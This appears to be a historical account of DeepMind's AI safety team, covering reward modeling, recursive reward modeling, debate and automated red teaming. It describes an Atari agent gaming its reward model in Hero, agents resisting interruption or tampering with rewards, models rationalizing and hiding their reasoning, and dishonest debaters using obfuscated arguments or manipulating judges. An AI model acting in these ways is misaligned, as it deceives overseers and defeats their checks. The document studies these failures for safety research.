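Orseau had studied idealized agents for years. In 2011 he and Mark Ring argued that an agent's shortcuts to reward could defeat any reward function, and he went on to ask what happens when an agent is part of the world it acts on. In 2016 he published a paper with Leike, Lattimore and Hutter, so he and Leike were already collaborating before Leike came to DeepMind.

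Victoria Krakovna came from statistics, with a doctorate from Harvard, and had also worked as an engineer at Google. In *Victoria Krakovna*, a short first-person profile from the Future of Life Institute, she said the rationality community, a movement of people interested in clear reasoning and often in the risks of AI, had convinced her that AI safety mattered. This led her to help found the institute while she was a student, and the researchers she met at its events drew her thesis toward machine learning. The thesis ended up being about interpretability, the study of how a trained system reaches its results.

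Two or three months after the report of her hiring, Krakovna (2017), in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, listed research areas including value learning (getting complicated human values into an AI system), anomaly detection and robust self-modification. Self-modification, in which an agent changes itself, became one of the gridworlds later that year. She said that many of her assumptions were likely to be wrong because general AI did not exist yet, and that her work "could be very important or it could be absolutely useless". She sometimes envied colleagues whose research had more immediate results.

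Jan Leike studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg, then did his doctorate under Hutter in Canberra. He went to the Future of Humanity Institute intending to do theoretical work, but moved to DeepMind after deciding that experiments were more valuable. On his website, which Business Insider quoted, he asked, "How do we design or learn a good objective function?"

Pedro Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge. He applied ideas from information theory and statistical physics to sequential decisions, in which each choice affects later ones. In 2018 he was the first author of the team's main attempt to define its subject.

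The dates for other members are less exact. Miljan Martic was at DeepMind by 2017, when he coauthored the gridworlds paper and a paper with OpenAI on learning goals from human preferences. Tom Everitt was there by November 2017, though his second affiliation suggests that he was finishing work in Canberra or dividing his time. Vishal Maini helped Ortega write the 2018 post. In December 2019, the Future of Life Institute's interviewer thanked Maini and Richard Ngo for helping with the questions for Leike, but this doesn't establish when either of them worked on the team.

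Leike told Wiblin and Harris that research scientists at DeepMind, who usually had doctorates, thought about what to try, and research engineers worked with them to build and tune the systems. He spent his own days reading, planning, attending meetings and talking to the engineers. He wished more people worked on safety, and said that money was not the obstacle. The team would have hired more people with a doctorate in machine learning or similar experience, but few people with that background were also excited about safety. By Legg's account, the obstacle in 2013 had been that people feared for their careers. Leike didn't mention that fear, though he may not have wanted to in an interview meant to attract applicants.

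He also thought that safety research needed no special training, and told listeners that people who could do machine learning research already had the skills. Many, he said, were in too much of a hurry to specialize in safety. DeepMind's hires fit this view. Krakovna and Ortega had doctorates in statistics and machine learning, and Leike described his as a machine learning doctorate, although it was largely theoretical.

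### Specification, robustness and assurance

The team started a public blog in September 2018. Krakovna announced it on LessWrong, under the username Vika, in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018). The opening post, by Ortega, Maini and colleagues, divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. They expected future posts to fit broadly within this framework, but said their views would change.

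Specification and robustness kept roughly the meanings they had in the gridworlds paper. For example, rewarding the warehouse robot for each box it carries through the door creates a specification problem, because the robot may carry the same box in and out all day. The team also counted harmful side effects, such as the broken vase, as specification problems.

A robot that learned to drive on dry ground has a robustness problem if it keeps the same speed on ice. Robustness also covers deliberate disturbances, such as images altered to fool a network. It includes safe exploration too, because an agent that learns by trial and error must avoid disastrous mistakes while learning.

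Assurance means that people can understand and control the system while it runs. They need to monitor it, for instance by using the robot's internal calculations to work out why it is heading for the door. They also need a way to enforce limits, such as a button that stops it.

The gridworlds paper had used only two categories, specification and robustness. These were enough for a set of tests with a hidden score for what the researchers wanted, but less suitable for describing a whole field, because people who run a real system have no such score and must find other ways to tell whether it is behaving well. Adding a third category, assurance, changed how some problems were classified. In the gridworlds, resisting interruption was a specification problem, since the agent's reward did not reflect the designers' wish to be able to stop it. In 2018 Ortega and Maini put interruptibility under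 assurance, as a means of control.

Both classifications are reasonable, which suggests that the categories describe ways of approaching a problem more than separate kinds of failure. The boundary between specification and robustness can also be unclear. Suppose every box the robot should fetch in training was red, and it learned to fetch red things. If it later fetches a fire extinguisher, its designers could blame the change of surroundings or conclude that it never had the right goal.

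The framework is also limited because it sorts problems without ranking solutions, so it gives no guidance about which methods would still work on a system more capable than the people supervising it. This gap was especially important given the team's interest in AGI, because it is much harder for a person to judge a long, technical plan than to judge whether a robot has brought in the right box.

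Researchers outside the team took up the terms quickly. In 2019, the organizers of *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at the leading machine learning conference ICLR, structured the event around them. They credited Ortega's post and applied the categories to subjects including fairness, security and formal verification. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, used the same categories in a brief on the safety of present-day machine learning. Researchers could use the terms whether or not they expected general AI soon, which probably helped the terms spread.

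### Three subteams

In December 2019, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that the team had a subteam for incentive theory, another for agent analysis, and an agent alignment team, which he led. He did not name the leaders of the other two or an overall head. Legg coauthored both 2017 papers, so he was evidently close to the work, but coauthorship doesn't show who reported to whom.

The incentive theory researchers tried to work out what an agent would have reason to do in a given situation, before anyone built it. In the simple two-room case, someone who knows the rewards and the chance of interruption can calculate that a Sarsa-type agent will avoid room 2, and can see that changing the learning rule removes the incentive. Leike said that this group modeled incentives "on a high level", so its results would not depend on the details of a particular neural network.

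Agent analysis researchers studied some of DeepMind's most advanced existing agents to try to find out how they made decisions, both by observing their behavior and by examining their neural networks. If an agent has stayed in room 1 for a thousand steps, an observer can't tell whether it is avoiding interruption or has never discovered that room 2 is worth visiting. One test would be to place it in room 2 without interrupting it, then see whether it later returned there. An observer could read the agent's estimates directly if it kept them in a table, but a neural network has no such table, so the researchers needed other methods.

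Leike's agent alignment team worked on reward modeling, in which a system learns the reward function from people's judgments of its behavior. In an early project with OpenAI, people compared pairs of short video clips until a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

These divisions only partly match the 2018 framework. Leike placed his own team's work under specification, and agent analysis fits best under assurance. Incentive theory could fit under either, since it can be used to identify a badly chosen reward or to predict whether an agent will resist control. None of the three focused mainly on robustness, which Pushmeet Kohli's separate team covered. This matching is an inference, but it suggests that the framework described safety research across DeepMind, and that the AGI team then concentrated on the parts that other teams were not already studying.

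It is unclear when the team split into these groups. In the interview published in March 2018, Leike described a single, small technical AI safety team, but Wiblin did not ask him about subdivisions. The team may have split in 2018 or 2019 as it grew.

Leike compared the arrangement to an investment portfolio. "We don't really know what will end up panning out," he said, so DeepMind pursued several approaches in parallel. He was most excited about methods that could scale to AGI and beyond, and he doubted that theory alone could make such systems safe. He wanted safety researchers to design the whole training procedure, not just an algorithm to add at the end.

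## What did Jan Leike do at DeepMind, and why did he leave?

Jan Leike worked at DeepMind from late 2016 to early 2021, mainly on training agents for tasks whose goals nobody can write down as a reward function. With colleagues there and at OpenAI, he showed that an agent could learn such a goal from people's judgments of short video clips. He then proposed that agents trained this way should help people judge more capable ones. He left to lead alignment research at OpenAI. He seems never to have explained the move publicly, so any account of his reasons is conjecture.

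### From proofs to experiments

During his master's degree, Leike worked on software verification, which uses logic to check that programs do what they should. When he became interested in AGI in about 2012, nobody knew what kind of system it would be. He told the Future of Life Institute that he therefore studied theory for his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, hoping for results that would apply to any system people built.

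Leike's doctorate was about AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent. Among its discouraging results was that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because its choices depend on which abstract computer defines simplicity. Leike also studied a variant that picks a possible world at random, favoring the likelier ones, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. In the long run, this variant learns to act optimally. AIXI also assumes that a computer could simulate its surroundings, but no computer can simulate AIXI, so it has no correct model of a world that contains another AIXI. With researchers at MIRI, Leike developed a variant that could model others of its own kind and learn to predict them.

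Leike then changed his plans because two DeepMind programs, AlphaGo and the Atari player DQN, convinced him that deep reinforcement learning "was going somewhere". This method combines reinforcement learning with large neural networks. It had very little theory for him to build on, and many capable people had already spent years trying to develop some. But researchers could run experiments without that theory, by changing an agent that already worked and seeing whether it became safer. Looking back, Leike thought he had got lost in technical details that mattered for publishing papers on AIXI but had little bearing on real systems.

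He gave Wiblin and Harris a more practical reason. Few people were doing experimental work on safety, so there was a lot left to find. He still wanted other people to work on theory, but it seemed harder to him. His choice also depended on an assumption he stated openly, that experiments on present systems are worthwhile if those systems resemble the ones people will build later. He had come to prefer experiments, so he left the Future of Humanity Institute for DeepMind after about six months.

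### Learning a reward from comparisons

At DeepMind, Leike soon began working with OpenAI. The collaboration's first paper was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. They wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognize the desired behavior but can't necessarily demonstrate it or describe it in a formula.

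In principle, a person could watch the agent and hand out the rewards. But the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could afford to supervise. The researchers instead trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict people's judgments, and used its predictions as the agent's reward. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect as much reward as possible from the reward model.
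2. The software selected pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long. A person chose the better clip or called them equally good. If the person couldn't compare them, the software discarded the pair.
3. The reward model adjusted to fit all the comparisons so far.

The reward model has to give a number for each moment, whereas people only compare whole clips. To connect the two, the researchers added up the predicted rewards within each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first clip is

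P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Then e² is 7.39 and e¹ is 2.72, so the prediction is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 also give 73%, and equal totals give 50%. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, because the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

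Training penalizes the reward model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so an unexpected answer changes the model more. Because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person was answering at random, which lowers the prediction from 73% to about 71%.

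To use people's time well, they also trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. They then taught some behaviors that had no score.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
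|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most games, but often below training on the real score |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Mostly succeeded, but changes of background confused the agent |

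People needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, so the tasks with real scores took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Human feedback had become affordable, as the researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the American minimum wage.

The evidence is somewhat limited because each result with human feedback came from a single run, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviors. For the other tasks they hired contractors, who knew nothing about the algorithm and worked from a description of one or two sentences, so those results are better evidence that ordinary users could teach an agent.

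In Enduro, human feedback even worked better than the real score with the same learning algorithm. The agent rarely passed another car by chance, so it had little to learn from the score, but people gave it credit for getting closer to passing one. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because such short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

The failure that most influenced Leike's later work happened when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training. As the agent improved, it reached situations unlike any in the early clips, and the reward model's predictions became unreliable. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so its rallies went on endlessly. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that neural networks are bad at recognizing when an input is unfamiliar, so the reward model kept assigning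 rewards with full confidence.

### The agent that fooled its reward model

Comparisons also carry little information. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated in a second paper with OpenAI, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, that a person making comparisons provides only a few hundred bits an hour. They added demonstrations, so the agent first imitated an expert player and then improved through comparisons. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and played better than people in two. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent must explore for a long time before finding any reward, comparisons alone led to no progress.

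In most of these experiments a program that knew the real score made the comparisons, which let the researchers run many more tests. The agent did worse in several games when real people made the comparisons, partly because they tried to help by preferring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This taught the agent to repeat pointless movements. In Montezuma's Revenge they also penalized the agent for dying, which the game's own scoring does not do.

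The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games, including Hero, the new agents' predicted reward rose sharply while their real scores collapsed, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier.

Leike explained the Hero case to the Future of Life Institute. In Hero, a player earns points by shooting spiders with a laser. The agent learned to stand very close to a spider, start firing, and turn around so that the shot went the other way. The reward model rewarded this because the shot looked certain to hit. The spider survived, so the agent could keep doing this forever.

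Ibarz and colleagues found persistent cheating of this kind only with frozen reward models. When comparisons continued during training, new feedback could mark the trick as bad once the agent began using it often. They concluded that keeping a person in the loop prevented the problem in Atari games. This is encouraging, but most of their feedback came from the program that had access to the real score and so couldn't be fooled. A human judge has to notice that the spider is still alive. Spotting such a trick is easy in Hero, but much harder in a task the judge doesn't fully understand.

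### Judging is easier than doing

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) set out a research agenda for extending the method to such tasks. Legg was again a coauthor, along with Martic, Tom Everitt and Vishal Maini from the safety team. The paper proposed that a reward model learn from people what an agent should achieve, while the agent works out for itself how to achieve it. Researchers could then inspect the goal separately from the behavior, and could use the same reward model with a more capable agent.

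They hoped to solve all specification problems together, instead of developing one technique for off switches and another for side effects. People would disapprove of any behavior that interfered with an off switch or did needless damage, and the reward model would learn this. They gave a short proof that a suitable reward function exists: one that rewards the agent only while its history belongs to the set of all possible acceptable histories. The proof is correct but doesn't help much in practice, since nobody can list the set. As they acknowledged, it leaves open whether a reward model could learn such a function from a practical amount of feedback.

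The agenda depended on two assumptions. The first was that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough. People learn each other's intentions, and neural networks had already learned other vague concepts, such as what makes an animal look like a cat.

The other was that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, Leike could recognize a backflip even though he couldn't do one. Leike and his co-authors also drew an analogy with mathematics, where one problem is to find a round trip through a network of towns that visits each town exactly once. With known methods, the time needed to find a route can grow exponentially with the number of towns, but checking a proposed route is quick. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have this gap. The analogy makes the assumption plausible in general, but can't show that it holds for a particular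 task, such as judging a business plan.

Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question. Leike and colleagues replied that the user could also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. This works only if people can tell a sound explanation from one that is merely persuasive. Leike and colleagues raised this worry about debate, a proposal from Geoffrey Irving and others in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, but it also applies to their own reply.

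### The recursive step

Leike and his coauthors proposed recursive reward modeling for results that are too long or too technical for a person to judge unaided. People first train an agent, A₁, by judging its work directly. A₁ then helps them judge the work of a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. A₂ helps them judge A₃, and so on. Each helper's task is different from that of the agent it helps evaluate, and the helper's task has to be easier.

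One of their examples was an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every round of feedback would take far too long. Other agents could summarize the plot, describe how the characters develop, and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the novel, and a person could train an agent to do it by reward modeling.

Leike gave the Future of Life Institute a more technical example. An agent designs a computer chip too complicated for even an expert to fully understand. But the expert knows which properties matter, such as speed and heat, and can train a helper to report on each. If the heat report is also too hard to judge, the expert divides that task again, until every task is simple enough for a person to judge directly. Training then starts with the simplest tasks and works up. Consulting the whole tree of people and helpers about everything the main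 agent does would be too slow, so a single reward model would learn to predict the tree's evaluations.

In December 2019 this was still "basically only in the idea stage", as Leike put it. A good test needed a task that was too hard for people to judge but easy enough for existing agents to learn, and few tasks met both conditions. He considered a chess test in which a beginner would judge whether a position was checkmate while a helper colored the squares under attack. This would show how well the system handled human mistakes, but he thought easier experiments could show the same thing. He also wanted to establish that ordinary reward modeling worked before building a tree of reward models.

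### Objections and replies

The authors described reward gaming, the kind of cheating that occurred in Hero, as possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. They noted that continued feedback had kept it under control in the successful Atari and simulated robotics experiments. They also suggested training agents to search for flaws in the reward model, much as security testers do with software, so that people could correct the flaws before another agent exploited them. This would require even more human feedback, perhaps too much to be practical.

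An agent might also bypass the reward model. In Super Mario World, a player can run arbitrary computer code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this. Leike and his coauthors suggested making the software and hardware more secure, and building agents that judge each plan by their current reward model. Such an agent has no reason to tamper with its reward, because its current model gives no credit for the result.

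Recursion can make errors accumulate. The judges at the bottom make mistakes, so the first helpers are slightly wrong and mislead the people training the next agents. As a hypothetical example, if each level reproduced the judgments of the one below with 95% accuracy and no errors canceled out, accuracy would fall to 77% after five levels. Leike and colleagues hoped that groups of agents checking for mistakes could make errors shrink. They called this an open question, and a year later Leike said the team had done little work on it.

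The user also has to divide up the task correctly. If nobody thinks to check how much heat the chip produces, the agent may design one that melts. The authors proposed that one agent could suggest a way to divide the evaluation and another could point out what the first had missed. Leike expected human experts to divide the evaluation by hand at first, perhaps three to five levels deep. He thought training agents to do it was very far off.

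Trial and error is also a poor way to learn about disasters. A cooking robot should know not to use poisonous ingredients without having to try them first. The authors suggested letting the agent imagine the results of its plans and asking people about the imagined results, or describing dangers to it in words. Another option was to block certain actions outright. A block is safer than a large penalty, because an agent may accept the penalty if it expects a larger reward afterward.

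The agenda offered less help with an agent that has the right reward function but still behaves badly. Such an agent may explore too little to find good behavior, or fail when conditions change. The Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked about mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that have developed goals other than the ones their training was supposed to teach. Leike said this was an open question and that he would like to see a demonstration of how they could arise. He also doubted that the method suited moral philosophy. A judge can say whether a book on ethics is original and interesting, but he didn't know how anyone would check that it had changed people's values for the better.

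Leike and his coauthors considered only one agent and one user, so they left out the question of whose preferences an AI system should follow when people disagree. Their agenda was a list of research questions that would help establish whether reward modeling could work, and they warned readers not to take it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They were fairly cautious, though they believed reward modeling was the most promising approach available.

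### Safety inside the AGI project

Leike wanted alignment researchers inside the projects that build AGI, where they could understand the technology in detail and be present when others made decisions about it. The 2018 agenda applied the same idea commercially, aiming to make aligned agents as cheap and capable as any others so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones.

Someone who fears that AGI will arrive too soon could object to this approach, because a better way to give agents goals also makes them more useful. Leike and colleagues presented that usefulness as an advantage, since reward modeling would let companies use reinforcement learning outside games. Leike seems to have been less troubled by the objection. He told Wiblin and Harris that newcomers to the field worried too much about working on AI capabilities and should concentrate on building their skills, though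 this was career advice and didn't fully answer the objection.

By December 2019 his team was training agents to follow instructions in ordinary language inside DeepMind's 3D environments. The agenda had recommended this, because language lets people set many goals in the same environment. The reward model has to assess whether the agent followed a particular instruction, so it can't learn one fixed score. Leike said these tasks were much harder than Atari games and that reward modeling could "tackle them just fine". He was surprised by how far the method had scaled. But he gave no success rates in the interview, so these claims are only his impression of his own project.

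Leike hoped to see a prototype agent within five years that would plan using a reward model and a model of how the world responds to actions. Researchers could then test whether the agent interfered with its off switch, tampered with its reward or caused side effects.

### The move to OpenAI

Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021, according to the introduction to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 interview on an AI safety podcast. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him again that year, described him as OpenAI's head of alignment since 2021.

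His record suggests some possible motives, but nothing confirms them. One is the job itself, since he had led one of three subteams at DeepMind and was in charge of alignment at OpenAI. He also knew OpenAI well, and soon after the 2017 paper came out, he said he wished it and DeepMind would work together more closely. Finally, he believed that safety researchers should be inside the project that builds AGI. That had been a reason to work at DeepMind, but it would have been a reason to move if he had come to think OpenAI was more likely to build AGI first.

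Shared research interests are a less obvious explanation. In 2019 Leike contrasted his interest in agents that act in the world with OpenAI's interest in question answering and language models. He may have changed his mind about language models by 2021, or he may have cared more about the position. There is no sign of a quarrel with DeepMind. He was still encouraging people to apply there in December 2019, about a year before he left.

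It is unclear what happened to his subteam. Some of his former colleagues could have been on the Alignment Team or the Scalable Alignment Team, both of which were hiring in 2022. Irving, who led Scalable Alignment by March 2023, had co-written the Atari paper that used demonstrations while at OpenAI, so DeepMind still had someone who knew Leike's methods well.

The method became far more important after Leike left, and developers now usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. In an account published by 80,000 Hours, Leike explained that for ChatGPT, OpenAI's conversational AI system, people compare sample answers instead of video clips, and their preferences provide the training signal. MATS's *Jan Leike*, a profile from a program that trains AI safety researchers, credits him with prototyping the method at DeepMind and with work at OpenAI on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and InstructGPT,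 an earlier model that follows written instructions. He shares the credit for the prototype with others, including Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper. The paper said it followed earlier work on learning from preferences, and claimed to have made the technique work with deep reinforcement learning, on much more complex behavior than before.

Leike did not think this success had solved alignment. He told 80,000 Hours that the method would fail once people could no longer understand what a system was doing, because it would teach the system to avoid only the mistakes people notice. He still wanted to use AI to help people judge AI. By 2023 he grouped recursive reward modeling with debate and other techniques for doing this under the name "scalable oversight".

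In July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, began leading its new Superalignment team. They gave themselves four years to work out how to align AI systems much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had already secured. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then have it do most of the work. Leike said on the podcast AXRP that this system wouldn't need long-term goals of its own, because it could do many small tasks that people can check.

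Leike left OpenAI in 2024 for Anthropic, which Amodei, his coauthor on both Atari papers, now runs. His MATS profile lists him as a co-leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. The profile is undated but mentions a 2024 award, so it doesn't show whether he still held that position in 2026.

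## Who led the team after 2021, and how did its work change?

After Jan Leike left in early 2021, the team's most visible leaders were Geoffrey Irving and Rohin Shah. Irving's group tried to get large language models to explain and criticize their own answers, so that people could supervise the models. This was a large change from Leike's work, which had mostly involved training agents in games and 3D environments. Shah's group ran a wide range of smaller projects. The team also began to publish its views on how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

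### Irving, Shah and Legg

Irving came to DeepMind while Leike was still there. He wrote in an online comment that he had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019. At OpenAI, he had led the Reflection Team. Before that, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a biography from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, he helped lead a Google Brain project that used neural networks to prove theorems, and he worked on computational physics and geometry for employers including Pixar.

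Irving's interest in language models also dates from OpenAI. He, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had invented safety methods in which people and machines talk through a problem, but had studied them only as thought experiments and small mathematical models. To test the methods, they needed machines that could hold such a conversation. Irving said in AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) that he carried on similar work at DeepMind, where by then he led the Scalable Alignment Team. That team was not among the three subteams that Leike listed in December 2019, so it probably began later.

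Shah joined in late 2020, by his own account, and so overlapped with Leike for only a few months. He came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, he moved into safety in the fourth year of his doctorate, after becoming convinced it was important. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021) confirms that he was on the team by 1 January 2021. His dissertation started from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an AI system could learn some of what they want by observing those surroundings. An intact vase in a busy room, for instance, suggests that people have taken care not to knock it over.

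It is less clear when Shah began to lead the Alignment Team. He probably had some authority over hiring by May 2022, when he and Irving wrote the hiring post for both subteams and he told applicants what he looked for in a candidate. Victoria Krakovna named him as the leader in her March 2023 outline of the team's strategy.

Shane Legg's role is less clear. AXRP (2021) described him as DeepMind's chief scientist, which made him senior to both Irving and Shah. But Krakovna's outline listed a leader for each subteam and did not mention Legg, and Irving once wrote that he led "some of" DeepMind's technical AGI safety work without saying who led all of it. Irving and Shah may have reported to Legg, but this is a guess based on his rank and his long interest in the subject.

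### The division of 2022

In the hiring post, published on 13 May 2022, Shah and Irving explained that the Alignment Team came up with approaches to alignment and the Scalable Alignment Team made them scale, meaning that they would keep working as models became more capable. The post's date comes from *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), Krakovna's list of the team's writing on these subjects.

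| | Alignment Team | Scalable Alignment Team |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI systems that knowingly act against their designers' wishes | Getting AI systems to do what people want when people can't easily tell what that is |
| Projects | Many small ones | A few large ones |
| Test of whether an approach could scale | Mostly abstract argument | Experiments on the strongest language models available |
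| Jobs open | Research scientists and engineers | The same, plus cognitive scientists and software engineers |

Abstract argument let the Alignment Team try ideas much faster, but Shah and Irving acknowledged that it gave the researchers less useful feedback from reality, such as whether an idea would work on a real model. The Scalable Alignment Team's experiments each took a lot of engineering, so it could run only a few. Its methods relied on human judges, so it wanted cognitive scientists to study how those judges made mistakes.

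Each of Leike's three subteams had its own subject, whereas the new teams were divided by stage of research. Some of the old subjects continued within the Alignment Team. Tom Everitt's work on causes and incentives resembled that of the former incentive theory group, and the interpretability work resembled agent analysis. It is mostly unknown whether the same people did the work before and after the change.

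The division was also less clear in practice than the description suggests. The Scalable Alignment Team's main idea, debate, had come with Irving from OpenAI rather than from the Alignment Team.

### Getting a model to criticize itself

Irving's team started from the usual way of building a language model. Developers first train it to predict text from the internet, which makes it very capable, and then train it further on human judgments of its answers. Shah and Irving saw three ways this could go wrong. The judges may be mistaken or biased, or may not know enough. The model may hide its real reasoning. A model that reasons well in training may still fail in a new situation.

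Their plan had a part for each problem. Suppose a model reads thousands of medical papers and recommends a drug, and a doctor has to judge the recommendation.

One approach is to help people supervise the model. The model cites its evidence and argues against its own answers where they are wrong, and the doctor supervising it can consult other experts. One project in this direction was GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations from sources.

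The model might recommend the drug because it appears most often in the papers, then justify the choice with a respectable argument about clinical trials, so the doctor would be judging a rationalization. To make the model's explanations match its real reasoning, researchers can either have it reason openly, step by step, or examine its internal workings.

In red teaming, researchers try to make the model misbehave, because some faults are too rare to show up in ordinary use.

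Shah and Irving argued that none of these was enough alone. Helping the doctor does little good if the model's explanation is a rationalization. The doctor would also need help to use a truthful explanation, because a full record of the model's reasoning could run to terabytes. Even with both, the doctor would miss failures that happen once in a million answers. Red teaming can find those, but only if the researchers can recognize a failure, which again requires judging answers and reasoning.

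*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, a paper by Ethan Perez, Irving and others, automated part of the search for failures. As Irving described the method to AXRP, the researchers gave one model the beginning of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue until they had about a million. They asked the model under test all of these questions, and a classifier, a program trained to recognize bad answers, picked out the likely failures. They also trained the questioning model to get better at provoking them.

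The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether this depended on having a good classifier. Irving replied that it only had to avoid missing many bad answers, because people could check whatever it flagged. If it flagged 1% of a million answers, people would have 10,000 to read. Filan pointed out that a classifier that flagged everything would save no work. In later projects the researchers used people's verdicts to train better classifiers and then repeated the search.

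Sparrow, a dialogue agent the team had helped to build, did run into problems in new situations. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that it mostly avoided racist remarks when answering factual questions, but readily wrote racist poems after the researchers trained it on poetry.

Irving thought many safety researchers were concerned with whether a model would give honest explanations or ignore the exercise and deceive people. He acknowledged that his own work left this question out. He mostly assumed researchers could get a model to try roughly as asked, and worked on getting as much as possible out of its explanations. He believed alignment needed both kinds of work. His methods would have little to build on if nobody solved the problem of honesty.

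Filan also raised the objection that work like this speeds up AI development, which applies equally to Leike's reward modeling. Irving agreed that this was a real risk. But he argued that people's understanding of AI systems has to keep pace with the systems' abilities, and he saw no way to achieve that without methods that also made the systems more capable. His answer is more candid than Leike's 2018 agenda, which treated usefulness as an advantage, but it doesn't establish that the benefit is larger than the harm.

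### Debate

In debate, two AI systems give opposing answers to a question and take turns arguing for them, and a person decides who won. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* quotes the original proposal, which presented debate as a way to train agents on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly.

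A difficult question may involve far more considerations than anyone can read. If a debater could make ten points at each of six turns, there would be a million possible debates, and the judge would see only one. That one can still be informative if both sides argue well. Suppose a debater claims that a drug is safe, and the claim depends on fifty studies, one of them fraudulent. An honest opponent can point to the fraudulent study without discussing the other forty-nine, and the judge only has to check that study.

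This works under two conditions, which Shah and Irving explained by picturing all the possible debates as a tree. The tree has to contain every relevant consideration, and the debaters have to be trained well enough that the branch they follow reflects the whole tree. If the opponent can't find the fraudulent study, the judge will hear a debate about the wrong things.

By July 2022 Irving had changed his mind about parts of the scheme. In the original version the human judge stayed silent until the end. He now thought this was obviously wrong, because judges need to ask questions and say what they have understood so far. He expected debaters to learn to invite such input. For example, an honest debater who thinks she is winning would want to check with the judge before the end, in case the judge has misunderstood something and is siding with her opponent.

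Filan worried that a debater who learned this much about the judge could also manipulate the judge. Irving thought the benefit was much greater than the risk. He said he would not feel very safe if people were safe only because a malicious debater understood them badly. He wanted the rules of the game to make honesty the best strategy.

GopherCite was meant to supply debate with facts. Every argument eventually rests on claims that the judge can check, and there are few useful facts that every judge already knows. Quotations from sources add many more that a judge can check. Irving had earlier worked on summaries because he thought a judge could check a summary against the article alone. But the best summaries also explained jargon or converted currencies, which takes outside knowledge, so he wanted a system that could look things up.

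The team had not yet built the full system, with long debates over many rounds. Irving was confident that future models would criticize themselves in some way, but much less sure about the details. The theory also had a known problem. At OpenAI he had hired Beth Barnes, previously Legg's research assistant, to test debate with people in place of AI systems. Her debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She found several flaws in the rules and fixed them, but she couldn't find a rule to stop one strategy. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could only say there must be one somewhere, and the dishonest debater could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out.

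Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. In 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours that the problem still had no good solution and could affect any method in which AI systems help supervise AI systems. That would include Leike's recursive reward modeling. He added that current models could manage only a couple of rounds of debate before their accuracy fell, while people can argue for hours. The idea at the center of the team's 2022 plan was therefore still unproven in 2026.

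### How the Alignment Team chose its work

A researcher on the Alignment Team could start a project by convincing a manager that it was worth doing and recruiting enough colleagues. The project also needed a theory of change, an account of how it would reduce existential risk. Shah and Irving wanted this requirement to keep people from working on interesting ideas that had no connection to that risk. The manager judged whether the project would reduce the risk about as well as other work the researcher could be doing.

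Some of the team's projects in 2022 were conceptual, such as comparing ways to break the alignment problem into parts, or studying a future in which AI systems are so sophisticated that people can judge their results but not their reasoning. Others were experimental. Researchers built small demonstrations of systems that learned the wrong goal, and tried to explain grokking, in which a network that seems only to have memorized its training examples suddenly learns the general rule.

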